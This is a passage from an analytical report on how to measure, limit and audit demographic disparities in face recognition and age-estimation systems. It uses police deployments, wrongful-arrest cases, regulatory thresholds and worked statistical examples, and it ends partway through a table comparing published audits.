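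Ten people is a small sample, but the force's statement about significance is hard to accept if the comparison is with everyone who walked past. An exact 95% confidence interval for eight out of ten runs from 44% to 97%. In the 2021 census, 13.5% of Londoners were Black, and even the borough with the highest share was little more than a quarter Black. If a quarter of the scanned faces had belonged to Black people, the probability of eight or more of the ten false alerts being for Black people by chance would be about 1 in 2,400.

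The software may not be the only cause, however. A watchlist with a high proportion of Black people will produce more false alerts for Black passers-by even if the matcher confuses every group's members equally often. To separate the two causes, an auditor would need to know the ethnic makeup of the watchlists and of the passers-by. The passers-by would have to be counted separately, because the system keeps no data on people who do not match.

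If Black people accounted for a quarter of three million face scans, the ten errors work out to a false alert in about 1 in 94,000 scans of Black people, compared with 1 in 1.1 million scans of everyone else. The police can fairly call the rate for Black people very low, but critics can fairly object that it is 12 times the rate for everyone else.

Where the police put cameras also matters. Garbett found that 145 of the 231 deployments in 2025 took place in wards where the share of white residents was below the London average. Residents are an imperfect guide to who walks past, especially in Westminster, a centre for shopping and tourism that has had more deployments than any other borough. Police policy generally directs the cameras to places in the top quarter for crime or rising crime. That may be a sound reason for choosing them, but innocent people there still face more scans and therefore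 more false alerts.

### What an error costs

According to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer*, four of the ten people wrongly flagged in 2024–25 were not stopped, officers spoke to the other six for under five minutes each, and none was arrested. Human review therefore prevented four of the ten possible stops.

Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, had a worse experience in February 2024, before that period began. A camera near London Bridge matched him to a picture of his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers questioned him, asked him to prove who he was and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints, according to the High Court's press summary of *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026). A false alert between brothers is understandable, but the officers had much better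 evidence than the software did. SE Londoner reported that they held him for 30 minutes although he had shown them several identity documents.

Thompson and Big Brother Watch's director, Carlo, challenged the force's policy on using live cameras. The court dismissed their claim in April 2026 because it found that the policy set clear enough limits on officers' discretion. They did not challenge the policy under the public sector equality duty, so the judgment does not settle whether the system's error rates are lawful.

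Errors in searches of stored photos can do far more harm. By March 2026, US police had wrongly arrested at least nine people, most of them Black, after face recognition errors, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail for an assault he did not commit, after software matched him to a grainy picture of a man in a hood. Police held Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although the woman in the surveillance footage visibly wasn't pregnant. A white grandmother from Tennessee spent nearly six months in jail over a bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited, and lost her home because she couldn't pay her bills.

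In a test report, Gatlin's case would count as one false positive, the same as a two-minute conversation on a London street. In time alone, his 17 months in jail equal about 150,000 five-minute stops. An operator who puts the average harm per error into the formula should therefore check how much of that average comes from a few severe cases. In each of these cases, the harm also depended on police treating the software's false match as evidence and failing to look for anything that contradicted it.

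Nobody knows how often face recognition searches lead to wrongful arrests. New York's police made 2,878 arrests after such searches in their first five years of using the technology, but no count exists of how many of the suspects were innocent, and suspects may never learn that face recognition was used to identify them. POST notes that the technology was implicated in the wrongful arrest of an Asian man in Britain in January 2026.

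Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, shows what happens when several of the quantities in the formula are high for the same group. From 2012 to 2020 it used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters, and because of false matches, staff confronted customers, ordered some of them out and searched an 11-year-old girl. The company had put the system mainly in areas with disproportionately non-white populations. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, also found higher false-positive rates in stores serving mostly Black and Asian communities. These effects multiply, so a group with twice as many scanned visits as another and three times the false-alert rate would get six times as many false alerts. The FTC banned Rite Aid from using face recognition in its stores for five years.

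The Federation of American Scientists' report attributes errors to poor photos and badly trained employees as well as the software. It also warns that having a person confirm each match is not enough, because the software is often more accurate than people and errs on faces that people also find hard.

### When the fallback is slow or missing

Most false blocks at age checks and document gates cost little as long as the fallback works. A queue shows how suddenly that can change. Suppose 2,000 travellers an hour use a set of passport gates, and one officer, who can see 30 people an hour, deals with everyone whom the gates reject. If travellers arrive at random and some cases take longer than others, a standard queueing formula gives the average time from joining the queue to leaving the desk:

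Time in hours = 1 ÷ (30 − rejections per hour)

If the gates reject 1% of travellers, 20 people an hour need the officer, and each spends an average of six minutes there. If the gates reject 1.4%, the number rises to 28 and the average time to 30 minutes. At 1.5% the officer can't keep up, and the queue grows as long as travellers keep coming. An increase of less than half a percentage point turns a short delay into missed connections, most often for whichever group the gates reject most. A second officer would help those travellers more than a small improvement in the matcher.

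A face check at work can do more damage because the same person has to pass it repeatedly. Suppose a delivery app asks couriers for a selfie before each of 250 shifts a year, and wrongly rejects 1% of selfies from one group and 0.1% from another. If rejected couriers can try again in 30 seconds, the average courier loses 75 seconds a year in the first group and about eight in the second. If each rejection instead suspends the account for five days, the average courier loses about 12 days of work a year in the first group and about one in the second. The ratio between the groups is the same in both cases, but the difference grows from about a minute a year to 11 days of lost pay.

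Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier in England, lost access to his Uber Eats account in 2021 after the company told him it had found "continued mismatches" in the selfies he took to log in. He brought a race discrimination claim, funded by the Equality and Human Rights Commission, Britain's equality regulator, and the App Drivers and Couriers Union. The regulator was concerned that he had not been told how the process worked or given an effective way to challenge it. Whatever caused the mismatches, he lost his work because he had no quick way to appeal. Uber said its checks included human review and that automated face verification was not the reason he lost access. It paid him a settlement in 2024 before a final hearing, so the case never established how often the software failed for Black couriers.

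At an age check, the fallback may exclude some groups more than others. Suppose the check wrongly stops 12% of adults in each of two groups. In the first group, 5% of adults can't or won't upload a document, and in the second, 20%. The site then shuts out 0.6% of the first group and 2.4% of the second. An audit of the classifier would find identical error rates, even though adults in the second group are four times as likely to lose access.

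Even a successful upload may harm the user later. Discord said in October 2025 that a breach at a partner might have exposed pictures of identity documents belonging to about 70,000 users. Many of them were presumably adults who had sent a document only because Discord had doubted their age. The breach could have exposed far fewer pictures if the partner had deleted each one right after checking it.

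Adults cannot always avoid these checks by choosing another site. UK law requires "highly effective" age checks for pornography, so ticking a box to confirm age is not enough. But the regulator, Ofcom, accepts several methods besides documents, including checks through a credit card, a mobile network or a digital identity wallet, according to Lueks and colleagues. Under the European Commission's guidelines, platforms should use the least intrusive method when several are about equally effective. If one of these alternatives worked for half of the adults who couldn't or wouldn't upload a document, the shares shut out in the example would fall to 0.3% and 1.2%, without any change to the classifier.

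## Setting limits and correcting a disparity

Whether a system is good enough to use depends on its measured error rates and on how much error is acceptable. Someone has to set that limit, and should do so before seeing the results.

### Writing a pass mark

A pass mark should set a maximum rate for each kind of error in each group, at a given threshold and for a given population. For example, a website with an age limit of 18 and a challenge age of 25 might test its check on selfies that people like its users take with their own phones. For each combination of sex and ancestry, the check might be required to admit no more than 10% of 17-year-olds and stop no more than 15% of adults aged 30 to 40. Photos that the software cannot process would count as stops, and a minor who got in on any permitted attempt would count as admitted. The limits should apply to error rates rather than precision,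 because precision differs between groups with different base rates even when their error rates are the same.

A limit on average accuracy can miss failures that this pass mark would catch. Suppose Innovatrics's algorithm checked equal numbers of 17-year-old boys and girls from each of NIST's six regions of birth. At a challenge age of 25, it would admit about 4.8% of them, so its accuracy would be about 95.2%, which meets a 95% limit. It would still fail the pass mark, because it admits 22% of the girls born in West Africa and 17% of those born in East Africa.

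Utah has passed a law with a limit of this kind. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *Getting to 'yes' on safe social media for teens* that it would require age checks to be 95% accurate overall, though a court has blocked the law while NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, challenges it. If accuracy means the share of all users classified correctly, and 5% of users are minors, a check that admitted everyone as an adult would comply.

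Whoever sets the limit must also specify how sure the tester has to be that a product meets it. Suppose the limit is 5%, and one vendor's product admits 15 of 500 minors while another's admits 6 of 200. Both rates are 3%, but the 95% confidence interval reaches 4.9% for the first and 6.4% for the second. If the whole interval has to fall below the limit, only the first passes. Marshalkin (2026), in *Position*, reports that the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that certifies login technology, applies its limits to the upper end of an 80% interval.

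Requiring every group to pass makes the test harder to pass, even for fair software. If a product has a 90% chance of passing in each of 12 groups, and the results are independent, it has only a 28% chance of passing in all of them. The tester can raise that chance by recruiting more people. Merging groups would also raise it, but could hide differences between them.

### Limits on face matching

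NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) set limits on error rates for organisations that verify people's identities for US government services online. A matcher may accept no more than 1 in 10,000 pairs of different people and reject no more than 1 in 100 pairs of the same person. No more than 1 in 1,000 searches for duplicate accounts may return a false candidate. That rate grows with the size of the database, so the tester must use a database at least 90% as large as the real one.

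The guidelines also limit differences between groups, which few other rules do. Performance for any demographic group may be no more than 25% worse than for the overall population. For example, if the overall false non-match rate (FNMR) is 0.6%, no group's FNMR may exceed 0.75%.

Like other relative measures, this limit can favour the worse product. A matcher with an FNMR of 0.8% overall and 1.0% for its worst group would pass, while one with 0.1% overall and 0.2% for its worst group would fail. A maximum rate for each group would avoid this.

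Few testers could check the 25% limit properly. By the usual sample-size formula, a tester needs about 47,000 people per group to distinguish an FNMR of 0.6% from one of 0.75%, and about 2.8 million independent comparisons per group to distinguish a false match rate (FMR) of 0.01% from one of 0.0125%.

Many matchers would probably fail the FMR part of the rule if a tester could check it for narrow groups. For every algorithm in NIST's 2022 results, the worst group's FMR was at least six times the geometric mean. NIST requires providers to consider sex, age and skin tone where these affect performance, but the rule does not mention combinations of them. A provider that tested all women as one group would be much more likely to pass than one that tested older West African women separately.

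### Limits on age checks

ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture* reports that on 26 August 2026 a federal judge entered a consent judgment limiting age-check errors by Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Meta had settled with the attorneys general of almost every US state. Within a year, it must wrongly classify as adults fewer than 3% of users aged 13 to 15 and fewer than 10% of those aged 16 and 17. Zweifel-Keegan adds that the limits are looser if Meta develops its own technology with methods unlike those on the market, and that minors who trick the check do not count towards the limits.

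His account gives limits by age but none by sex or ethnicity. If the settlement has no such limits, Meta could comply with an estimator that admits one in five girls born in West Africa, as long as it does well enough on everyone else.

New York's rules under its SAFE for Kids Act, which restricts personalised feeds for minors, take effect on 25 January 2027. They allow platforms to misclassify 1% of children aged 8 to 13 as adults, 2% of those aged 14 and 15, 8% of 16-year-olds and 15% of 17-year-olds. At a challenge age of 25, on NIST's photos and with equal numbers of each age, ROC's 2023 algorithm would meet both of Meta's limits but fail New York's limit for 14- and 15-year-olds, because it admits nearly 3% of them. It also admits 10.3% of 17-year-olds. This rate isn't visible under Meta's limit, which pools 16- and 17-year-olds.

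The NYC Health Department (2025) objected to New York's proposed rules because a method could meet the 15% limit overall while admitting far more 17-year-olds of one sex or ethnic group than of another. It cited NIST's tests of age estimation as evidence that such differences occur.

New York also sets no limit on false blocks. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *As Age Assurance Moves Into Practice* argues that this encourages platforms to choose methods that turn adults away. NIST's results support the argument. With a challenge age of 36, even Hangzhuo AIlu's weak algorithm admits fewer than 1% of 17-year-olds. But a perfect estimator with the same challenge age would stop a third of adults, if their ages were spread evenly from 18 to 71. The rules do require testers to measure false blocks, and users can appeal.

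Accounts of the rules disagree about whether inconclusive results, which a dark photo might produce, count as false passes. Zweifel-Keegan says that they do, but the wording quoted in Biometric Update's *New York puts accuracy minimums for age assurance into effect* excludes them. The Knight-Georgetown Institute explains that a platform may presume that a user is an adult if every method it offers is inconclusive and it has no other knowledge that the user is a minor. If the count excludes inconclusive results, a 14-year-old who gets in this way will not count against the limit.

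An accredited third party must test each method every year, and platforms must keep the results for at least ten years, according to ZwillGen's *New York’s Final Rules for Kids Set a New Benchmark* (2026). Platforms do not have to publish the results, so a parent or researcher will not be able to look up how often a platform's check fails for girls.

### Criteria without numbers

In the UK, Ofcom's *Part 3 guidance on highly effective age assurance* tells websites to use methods that are technically accurate, robust, reliable and fair. It names suitable measures, including false positive and false negative rates, but sets no maximum for any of them. Companies asked for numerical limits during Ofcom's consultations, and an Ofcom official replied that such limits "may play a role" over time, according to Biometric Update's *Start assessments now and consider age assurance robustness*. In March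 2026, a joint statement by Ofcom and the UK's data protection regulator repeated the criteria but still did not explain how to assess them, according to PC Gamer's *UK regulators explain what highly effective age assurance*.

A regulator can apply flexible criteria to credit card checks and face scans alike, and need not rewrite them when the technology improves. But Ofcom's definition of fairness would be hard to use even as a guide. Ofcom describes "error parity" as equal numbers of errors for different groups. If a check makes 20 errors among 1,000 white users and 20 among 100 Black users, the numbers are equal, but a Black user is ten times as likely to suffer an error. Error parity also doesn't separate false passes from false blocks, so a check that wrongly admits as many girls as it wrongly blocks men could satisfy it. Ofcom's alternative, "outcome parity", means equal numbers of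 positive or negative results, which would be wrong for any site where one group's visitors are younger than another's.

The European Commission's guidelines also set criteria but no maximum error rate. Germany instead regulates how providers control access to pornography and other content harmful to minors. Lueks and colleagues explain that, in practice, providers need an approved system that identifies each user and authenticates them at every visit.

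Australia's law requires social media companies to take "reasonable steps" to keep under-16s from holding accounts, and the regulator's 2025 guidance set no minimum accuracy. The international standard ISO/IEC 27566-1 provides a framework for describing and assessing age checks but leaves others to set the acceptable error rate.

| Rule | Maximum false passes | Maximum false blocks |
|---|---|---|
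| NIST identity guidelines (face matching) | 0.01% | 1% |
| EU Entry/Exit System, for border checks (face matching) | 0.05% | 1% |
| FIDO certification (face matching) | 0.01% | 5% |
| Meta settlement (age) | 3% at 13 to 15, 10% at 16 and 17 | None reported |
| New York (age) | 1% at 8 to 13, 2% at 14 and 15, 8% at 16, 15% at 17 | None |
| Ofcom, European Commission, Australia, ISO/IEC 27566-1 (age) | None | None |

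The border and FIDO figures come from Marshalkin, who works for a company that sells identity checks.

### A stricter threshold for everyone

When a system misses its pass mark for one group, the quickest fix is to move the threshold. Suppose an age estimator overstates the ages of men and boys by one year on average and the ages of women and girls by four. For people of the same age and sex, its estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3.5 years.

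| Challenge age | 17-year-old boys admitted | 17-year-old girls admitted | 26-year-old men stopped | 26-year-old women stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 for everyone | 2.3% | 12.7% | 28% | 8% |
| 28 for everyone | 0.2% | 2.3% | 61% | 28% |
| 25 for males, 28 for females | 2.3% | 2.3% | 28% | 28% |

Raising the challenge age to 28 for everyone gives girls the protection that boys had before. But it also means that more adults are challenged, and young men are affected most, even though the software was already admitting few boys. Yoti's 2025 algorithm showed the same tradeoff in NIST's tests.

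This may still be the right choice if the fallback is quick and private, since the site can make the change in a day. With a watchlist, however, a stricter threshold misses more wanted people, which is why UK police reversed theirs.

### Different thresholds for different groups

The last row of the table seems to show a better solution. Girls have the same protection as boys, and a 26-year-old woman is as likely as a man of her age to have to show a document. The argument from equal error rates is that the software overstates women's ages by three years more than men's, so setting the threshold for women three years higher only corrects its mistake.

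The objection to separate thresholds is that the site would treat two people with the same result differently. If the software estimates that a man and a woman are both 26, he gets in and she has to upload her driving licence, solely because of her sex. The software usually overestimates women's ages, but it may not have overestimated hers. A supporter of separate thresholds could reply that any threshold judges individuals by how the software performs on other people. That is true, but a common threshold doesn't single anyone out by sex or race.

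Separate thresholds also work this well only when the software's errors for one group are shifted upwards. Suppose instead that it overstates everyone's age by one year on average, but its estimates for women have a standard deviation of five years. A challenge age of 28 for women would again equalise false passes at 2.3%, but 58% of 26-year-old women would have to use the fallback, compared with 28% of men. No threshold can make up for the software's lower accuracy for women.

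The operator also has to know which group each person belongs to. If the site asks, a 17-year-old girl can say that she is a boy and have a 12.7% chance of getting in. If a second classifier guessed sex from the photo and mistook 10% of girls for boys, the false-pass rate for girls would rise from 2.3% to 3.3%, assuming that those girls look no older than the rest. Ancestry is harder to establish, because many people belong to several groups or to none that the tester used, and few visitors to an adult website would want it to guess their ethnicity.

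NIST requires a fixed threshold in its identity guidelines and calls changing it for each group "not feasible". That seems too strong for passport gates, because a passport states its holder's sex, date of birth and nationality. A gate could require a higher score for passports belonging to older Nigerian women, whose photos some matchers often wrongly match to each other. This would protect them from impostors, but the gate would also reject more of them, unless the matcher also gives them higher scores against their own photos.

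### What discrimination law allows

In the US, the Constitution limits how far a government can treat men and women differently. Oklahoma once let women buy low-strength beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. The state defended the rule with figures showing that police had arrested 2% of young men and 0.18% of young women for drunk driving. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), the Supreme Court struck the rule down because the link between sex and drunk driving was too weak to justify it. A higher challenge age for women is a lighter burden than Oklahoma's rule, since any adult woman could still get in with a document, but a state that required a higher age for women would have to defend treating them differently from men. Treating people differently by race would face an even stricter test.

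The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids using different cutoff scores on employment tests based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. This rule covers hiring and promotion, so it may not apply to a selfie check that couriers complete before a shift. Federal law covers private websites less fully, but some states go further. California's Unruh Act, for example, bars businesses from discriminating between customers by sex or race.

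In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 bars service providers from treating someone less favourably because of race or sex, and they generally cannot justify doing so. A single threshold that stops more people in one group may count as indirect discrimination unless it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. A website could therefore find it easier to defend a single threshold with unequal results than separate thresholds for each group that equalise them. Ofcom notes only that providers may have obligations under the Act.

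EU law draws a similar distinction. In the *Test-Achats* case (2011), the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exemption that let insurers use sex-based statistics to charge men and women different premiums. EU data protection law also treats ethnic origin as sensitive, so an operator needs special grounds to record or infer it. These cases concerned beer and insurance, and a court might be more willing to accept a correction for a measured fault in software, but an operator who relied on that would be taking a considerable risk.

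### Retraining or replacing the algorithm

Correcting the software can achieve the same result without the legal risk. If the developer retrained the estimator in the table so that it overstated women's ages by only one year, a single challenge age of 25 would produce the error rates in the last row without the site needing to know anyone's sex.

The usual way to correct a disparity is to add training photos of the group that the software fails. Ofcom expects developers to train on data that reflects the diversity of the people who will use the check, and to find the cause and retrain when results are unreliable. Retraining takes longer than moving a threshold and needs photos with reliable ages, which may be scarce for the groups that need them. Collecting them also means asking more children in those groups for photos. The developer must not train on the photos from the failed test, or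 repeating the test will show only that the software has learned those faces.

Results from successive versions are mixed. In NIST's tests, Neurotechnology's update improved results for boys born in West Africa but not for those born in East Asia, and Dermalog's made results worse for East Asian girls. These results don't show whether retraining caused the changes, because developers also alter other things between versions. An operator should therefore retest every group after an update, including those that passed before.

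Switching vendors can be faster. The Home Office's replacement for the police database software made far fewer errors on the same photos, and those errors were spread more evenly across groups. When a product like that is available, switching benefits almost everyone, and the operator pays to buy and test it. That makes it hard to justify keeping an algorithm that fails one group and compensating with a threshold change that worsens results for everyone else.

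### Better photos

Some groups have higher error rates because the camera photographs them poorly. Better lighting can bring out detail in dark skin, and a camera that adjusts its height can photograph very short and very tall people from the front. At a document gate, these changes mostly reduce false blocks, without making results worse for anyone else. The results of Cook, Howard and colleagues suggest that a good capture system can remove most of the effect of skin tone, but it will do much less to reduce false matches.

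A website cannot control the lighting in which its users take photos. It can ask for another photo when the first is too dark, but someone with a cheap phone may never take one that the software accepts. The site would then have fewer wrong estimates but more people with no estimate. If the pass mark counts failed photos as false blocks, the operator cannot present this as an improvement. NIST tells identity providers to test on the devices their users are likely to have.

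### A different fallback

An operator can also reduce the harm from errors without reducing the errors themselves. New York requires platforms that check government documents to offer at least one other method. It also limits the harm from a false block. ZwillGen explains that a platform can't exclude a minor whose parents have not consented to a personalised feed, and must offer the service without that feed. An adult whom the check mistakes for a minor therefore keeps the account but loses the personalised feed, at least until an appeal succeeds.

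This remedy helps people who are wrongly stopped but not those harmed by a false pass. A new fallback can also let in more minors or impostors. NIST allows software that checks identity documents to accept up to 10% of fraudulent ones and reject up to 10% of genuine ones. If a matcher often rejects people in one group, sending them to a document check will still leave some locked out.

NIST recommends "trusted referees" for people whom automated checks fail. These are trained staff who can examine other evidence and decide, in person or by video. NIST suggests them for disabled and older people, homeless people and others who may lack documents or internet access. Staff cost more than software. They also make mistakes when comparing faces, so NIST requires providers to train them and test them every year. A provider must also record why each person needed a referee and what the referee decided.

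## Checking the system once it is in use

An audit tests one version of the software at one threshold, using one set of photos of one group of people. A product that meets its pass mark in March may fail to meet it in December if the vendor, the operator or the people using the gate have changed.

### How a result goes out of date

Cognitec released version 5.5 of its matching software in 2020. According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, the UK's Police National Database still ran that version when the Home Office published NPL's test in December 2025, although Cognitec had reached version 5.9. The company said that since version 5.5 it had replaced the component that finds faces in a picture and greatly reduced bias. In NIST's results for Cognitec, the false match rate for women over 65 born in West Africa, the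 group with the most errors, fell from 1.9% to 0.5% between 2018 and 2024. But a police force that quoted the newer figure would have been describing software it did not run. Police in New South Wales licensed a Cognitec algorithm in 2011, never updated it and stopped using it in 2025.

Updates cause the opposite problem, because they leave the operator with test results for software it no longer uses. Essex Police, a force east of London, uses Corsight's software in its camera vans. After a University of Cambridge trial found that the system recognised some groups more often than others, the force asked its supplier for improvements. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reports that the supplier has made changes to reduce the disparity, but it gives no version numbers, so readers cannot tell whether either the Cambridge results or NPL's apply to the software now in the vans. Rankings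 also go out of date quickly. Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reported in September that the best-performing matchers had changed again, while differences between groups remained.

An operator can also end up using a threshold that was justified by a test of different software. Essex Police once said that it would use a threshold of "0.6 or above" to make false-alert rates equal across groups. Big Brother Watch pointed out that this number came from NPL's test of NEC's software, not Corsight's, which Essex Police used, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*.

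Databases change as well. Police inspectors found in November 2026 that forces had kept custody photos they should have deleted, as Bot Mutiny reported, so some false candidates will be people whose photos should no longer be in the database. At an age check, the users and their phones may change. A site that becomes popular in schools will admit more minors even if its error rates stay the same, and a new phone that smooths skin by default might make adults look younger and send more of them to the fallback.

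### What the regulator was not told

The Home Office had evidence of uneven errors in the police database well before it published NPL's results. Wilding and Boffey report that the department's own tests in 2022 found more false positives for women than for men. The department commissioned NPL's test in the winter of 2023, and police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, found out only in late November 2025. Its deputy commissioner, Emily Keaney, called this disappointing in the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), given its regular meetings with the Home Office and police bodies.

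The APCC complained that nobody had told the affected communities either, and that the lack of known harm was "more by luck than design". To its credit, the Home Office had ordered the test itself, published unflattering results and already bought a replacement, and it asked the police inspectorate to investigate. But police chiefs knew about the bias for 14 months before the ICO did, and in that time the police raised the threshold and lowered it again without the regulator's scrutiny.

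*ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the ICO has since audited five forces and found that they still need to make significant improvements, including in how they check for accuracy and bias. The government plans a new independent body with powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards (Home Office, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*, 2026). That body would still depend on what forces told it, so the law should also require operators to report any known disparity by a fixed deadline.

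### Errors that never reach the records

Once a classifier is in use, its operators usually learn whether a decision was correct only when someone it blocked later proves they should have been given access. Comparisons between groups based on these records can therefore be misleading.

Suppose 10,000 adults from each of two groups try to enter a website, and the operator counts a false block whenever a blocked person proves their age.

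| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Adults wrongly stopped | 400 (4%) | 800 (8%) |
| Share of them who prove their age | 60% | 25% |
| False blocks the operator records | 240 (2.4%) | 200 (2.0%) |

The check wrongly stops adults in group B twice as often as adults in group A, but the operator's records show a slightly higher rate for group A. This happens because group A's appeal rate is 2.4 times group B's, which more than offsets the twofold difference in errors. An operator who trusted these records might retrain the software for the wrong group.

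The operator cannot correct the figures by dividing by the appeal rate, because it does not know how many of the people who left were adults. Suppose the check also stopped 475 minors in each group, none of whom appealed successfully. The operator would then have 635 unexplained departures in group A and 1,075 in group B. The true number of false blocks could be from 240 to 875 in group A and from 200 to 1,275 in group B, so the operator cannot tell from its records which group fares worse.

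Appealing can be unpleasant enough to put people off. Staff at a Sainsbury's supermarket in London ordered Warren Rajah to leave after the shop's face recognition system raised an alert about someone else. According to SmarterArticles' *Facial Recognition in Shops* (2026), he had to send his passport and a headshot to Facewatch, which supplies the system, to confirm that he was not on a watchlist. Someone unwilling to give a face recognition company more pictures of their face could not have got that confirmation. Sainsbury's and Facewatch both said that the software had worked and that staff had approached the wrong man. If so, his case should be counted in an audit of the whole access process, including what staff do, though not in an audit of the software alone.

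### Finding the missing errors

An operator can estimate the missing errors by checking a random sample of people, including some it admitted. Suppose an age check admits 50,000 people and stops 10,000. The operator asks a random 1,000 of those admitted to prove their age and finds ten minors, which suggests the check admitted about 500 minors in total. A similar check on 500 of those stopped finds 450 minors, which suggests about 9,000 minors were stopped. The estimated false-pass rate, the share of minors who were admitted, is then 500 ÷ 9,500, or 5.3%.

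The weakness of this method is that minors will often refuse. If another 60 of the 1,000 people who were admitted closed the page when asked, and all were minors, the false-pass rate would be 28%. The operator should publish both figures and try to reduce refusals, for example by paying people to take part. Random checks also make adults hand over documents after the face scan has cleared them, though the scan was meant to spare them that intrusion. The equivalent at a police camera would be stopping passers-by without suspicion, which would be far harder to justify.

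Test subjects avoid that problem, because the tester knows who they are before they reach the gate. In the Essex trial, 188 actors walked past cameras that police were using from marked vans in Chelmsford. Biometric Update reported that the system recognised 50.7% of the people on the watchlist at the force's threshold of 55. The figure in NPL's test was 89% at the same threshold. Both figures may be right, since the cameras, streets and crowds were different, but a force that relied on NPL's result would greatly overestimate how many wanted people it catches.

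The force could not have found this in its own records. *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026) reports that the force's cameras had scanned 2,586,230 faces and raised 350 correct alerts and four false ones. The system missed about 43 listed people if it recognises 89% of them, and about 340 if it recognises 50.7%. The force reviews its stops every quarter by age, gender and ethnicity, but the review cannot include people who never set off an alert.

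The trial also raised doubts about whether false alerts affected all groups equally. *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, by Wilding and Booth, reports that four of the six people the system misidentified were Black, although only a quarter of the participants were. If everyone were equally at risk, the chance of four or more of the six being Black would be about 4%, and the Cambridge researchers wrote that chance alone was an unlikely explanation. Essex Police nevertheless states that neither study found evidence of disproportionate false identification.

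Six errors are very few, and most such trials are small because volunteers are expensive. Volunteers photographed just before the trial will also resemble their watchlist pictures more closely than a wanted person resembles a custody photo taken years ago. Testing an age check this way requires minors, their parents' consent and a supervisor. British trading standards officers already use teenagers in a similar way, sending them into shops to try to buy alcohol.

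The easiest data to collect come from the system's own logs. An operator can track every day how many people the system stops, how many start the fallback and how many give up, and compare the figures by type of phone or software version. A sudden jump after an update shows that something has changed, but not whether the software got worse or more minors arrived. For the police database, a comparable measure is the share of searches that return a possible match. In the year to March 2026, UK police made 291,341 searches of stored images and 74% returned a possible match, according to inspectorate figures in CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026). That is much closer to the 56% before police raised the threshold than to the 14% afterwards, but these searches may not all have used the national database, and a larger database would also return more matches.

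Rerunning a fixed test set after every update shows the effect of the software change alone. The volunteers in NPL's 2022 trial agreed to further police evaluations, so each new test on their pictures costs much less than the first. But a fixed set cannot reveal problems caused by a new camera or a change in the population using the system, and its photos grow less like current ones every year.

Counting live errors is a slow way to judge an update. Essex Police resumed its deployments in April 2026, and Corsight later announced that the system had scanned 353,000 faces without a false match, according to Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*. If the software had not improved on its earlier rate of four false alerts in about 2.6 million faces, the force would still have had a 58% chance of seeing none.

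Errors in live use can also have causes that no software update would fix. Essex Police told its ethics committee that most false alerts came from poor pictures that staff had loaded into the system, according to ecda's *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025). The supplier now rejects such pictures. That should reduce false alerts, but the system can no longer search for anyone whose only available picture is poor.

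### Measuring groups that the operator does not record

Few websites know their visitors' ethnicity, and many don't know their sex. The simplest way to find out is a voluntary survey. The site should run the survey before the check, because many people the check blocks will leave without answering. Even then, people who expect to be treated badly may be less likely to respond, and minors who lie about their age may lie about other things.

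Testing the system on users who consent to take part gives better data but costs more. An auditor recruits users, checks their ages, records their sex and ancestry, measures their skin tone and asks them to use the gate on their own phones. The auditor can then measure both kinds of error for each group. The people who agree will tend to trust the company and own valid documents, so the auditor needs to make a deliberate effort to recruit people who distrust it or lack valid documents. Detecting a doubling of a small error rate can take thousands of people per group.

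An operator that knows only roughly where its users live can compare areas. Suppose group B makes up 60% of adults in one district and 10% in another, and the site stops 6.4% of adults in the first and 4.4% in the second. Dividing the two-point difference in stop rates by the 50-point difference in group B's share gives an estimate that the site stops group B four percentage points more often than everyone else. But if people in the first district also had cheaper phones, which raised the rate there by one point for everyone, the same calculation would give six points, although the real gap would still be four. The method is also useless for comparing men and women, because nearly every district has similar numbers of both. It is best used to decide where to recruit a consented sample.

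Checking for discrimination requires data that can make discrimination easier, and a list of an adult website's visitors with their ethnicities would be dangerous in a breach. For this reason it is better to collect ethnicity from a small sample than to ask every visitor, but differences between groups should still be measured. The auditor needs only totals, not a permanent file on every visitor, and can hold the sample separately from the operator, delete names once the ages are checked, and publish no figures for very small groups. UK data protection law allows organisations to process ethnicity data to monitor equal treatment, with safeguards.

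Police have less excuse, because custody records already include people's ethnicity. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) tells forces to test routinely for bias, including bias that comes from who is on the watchlist. Yet Essex Police does not normally collect demographic data on its watchlists because, it says, it chooses people using only crime data and intelligence. A watchlist compiled without regard to ethnicity can still contain many more people from one group than another, which increases false alerts for the group with more people on the list.

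### What a public audit has to state

An outsider should be able to recalculate the main results and judge whether they apply to a particular gate. For that, a report needs to give:

- the exact software version, the test date and the cameras or photos used
- the thresholds tested and the one in use
- the number of people, attempts and errors in each group, with the uncertainty in each rate
- the size and make-up of any database, or the ages of the minors tested
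- every failed photo, exclusion and manual correction
- who paid for the test and who approved its publication

NIST's age-estimation reports, NPL's report on Cognitec, and Yoti's white papers on its own age estimator meet these requirements to different degrees.

| | NIST | NPL | Yoti |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the test | NIST | NPL, for the Home Office | Yoti |
| Faces | US government archives | 401 volunteers and about 180,000 custody photos | Yoti's own collection |
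| Groups | Sex, age and region of birth | Sex, age and ethnicity | Sex, age and three bands of skin tone |
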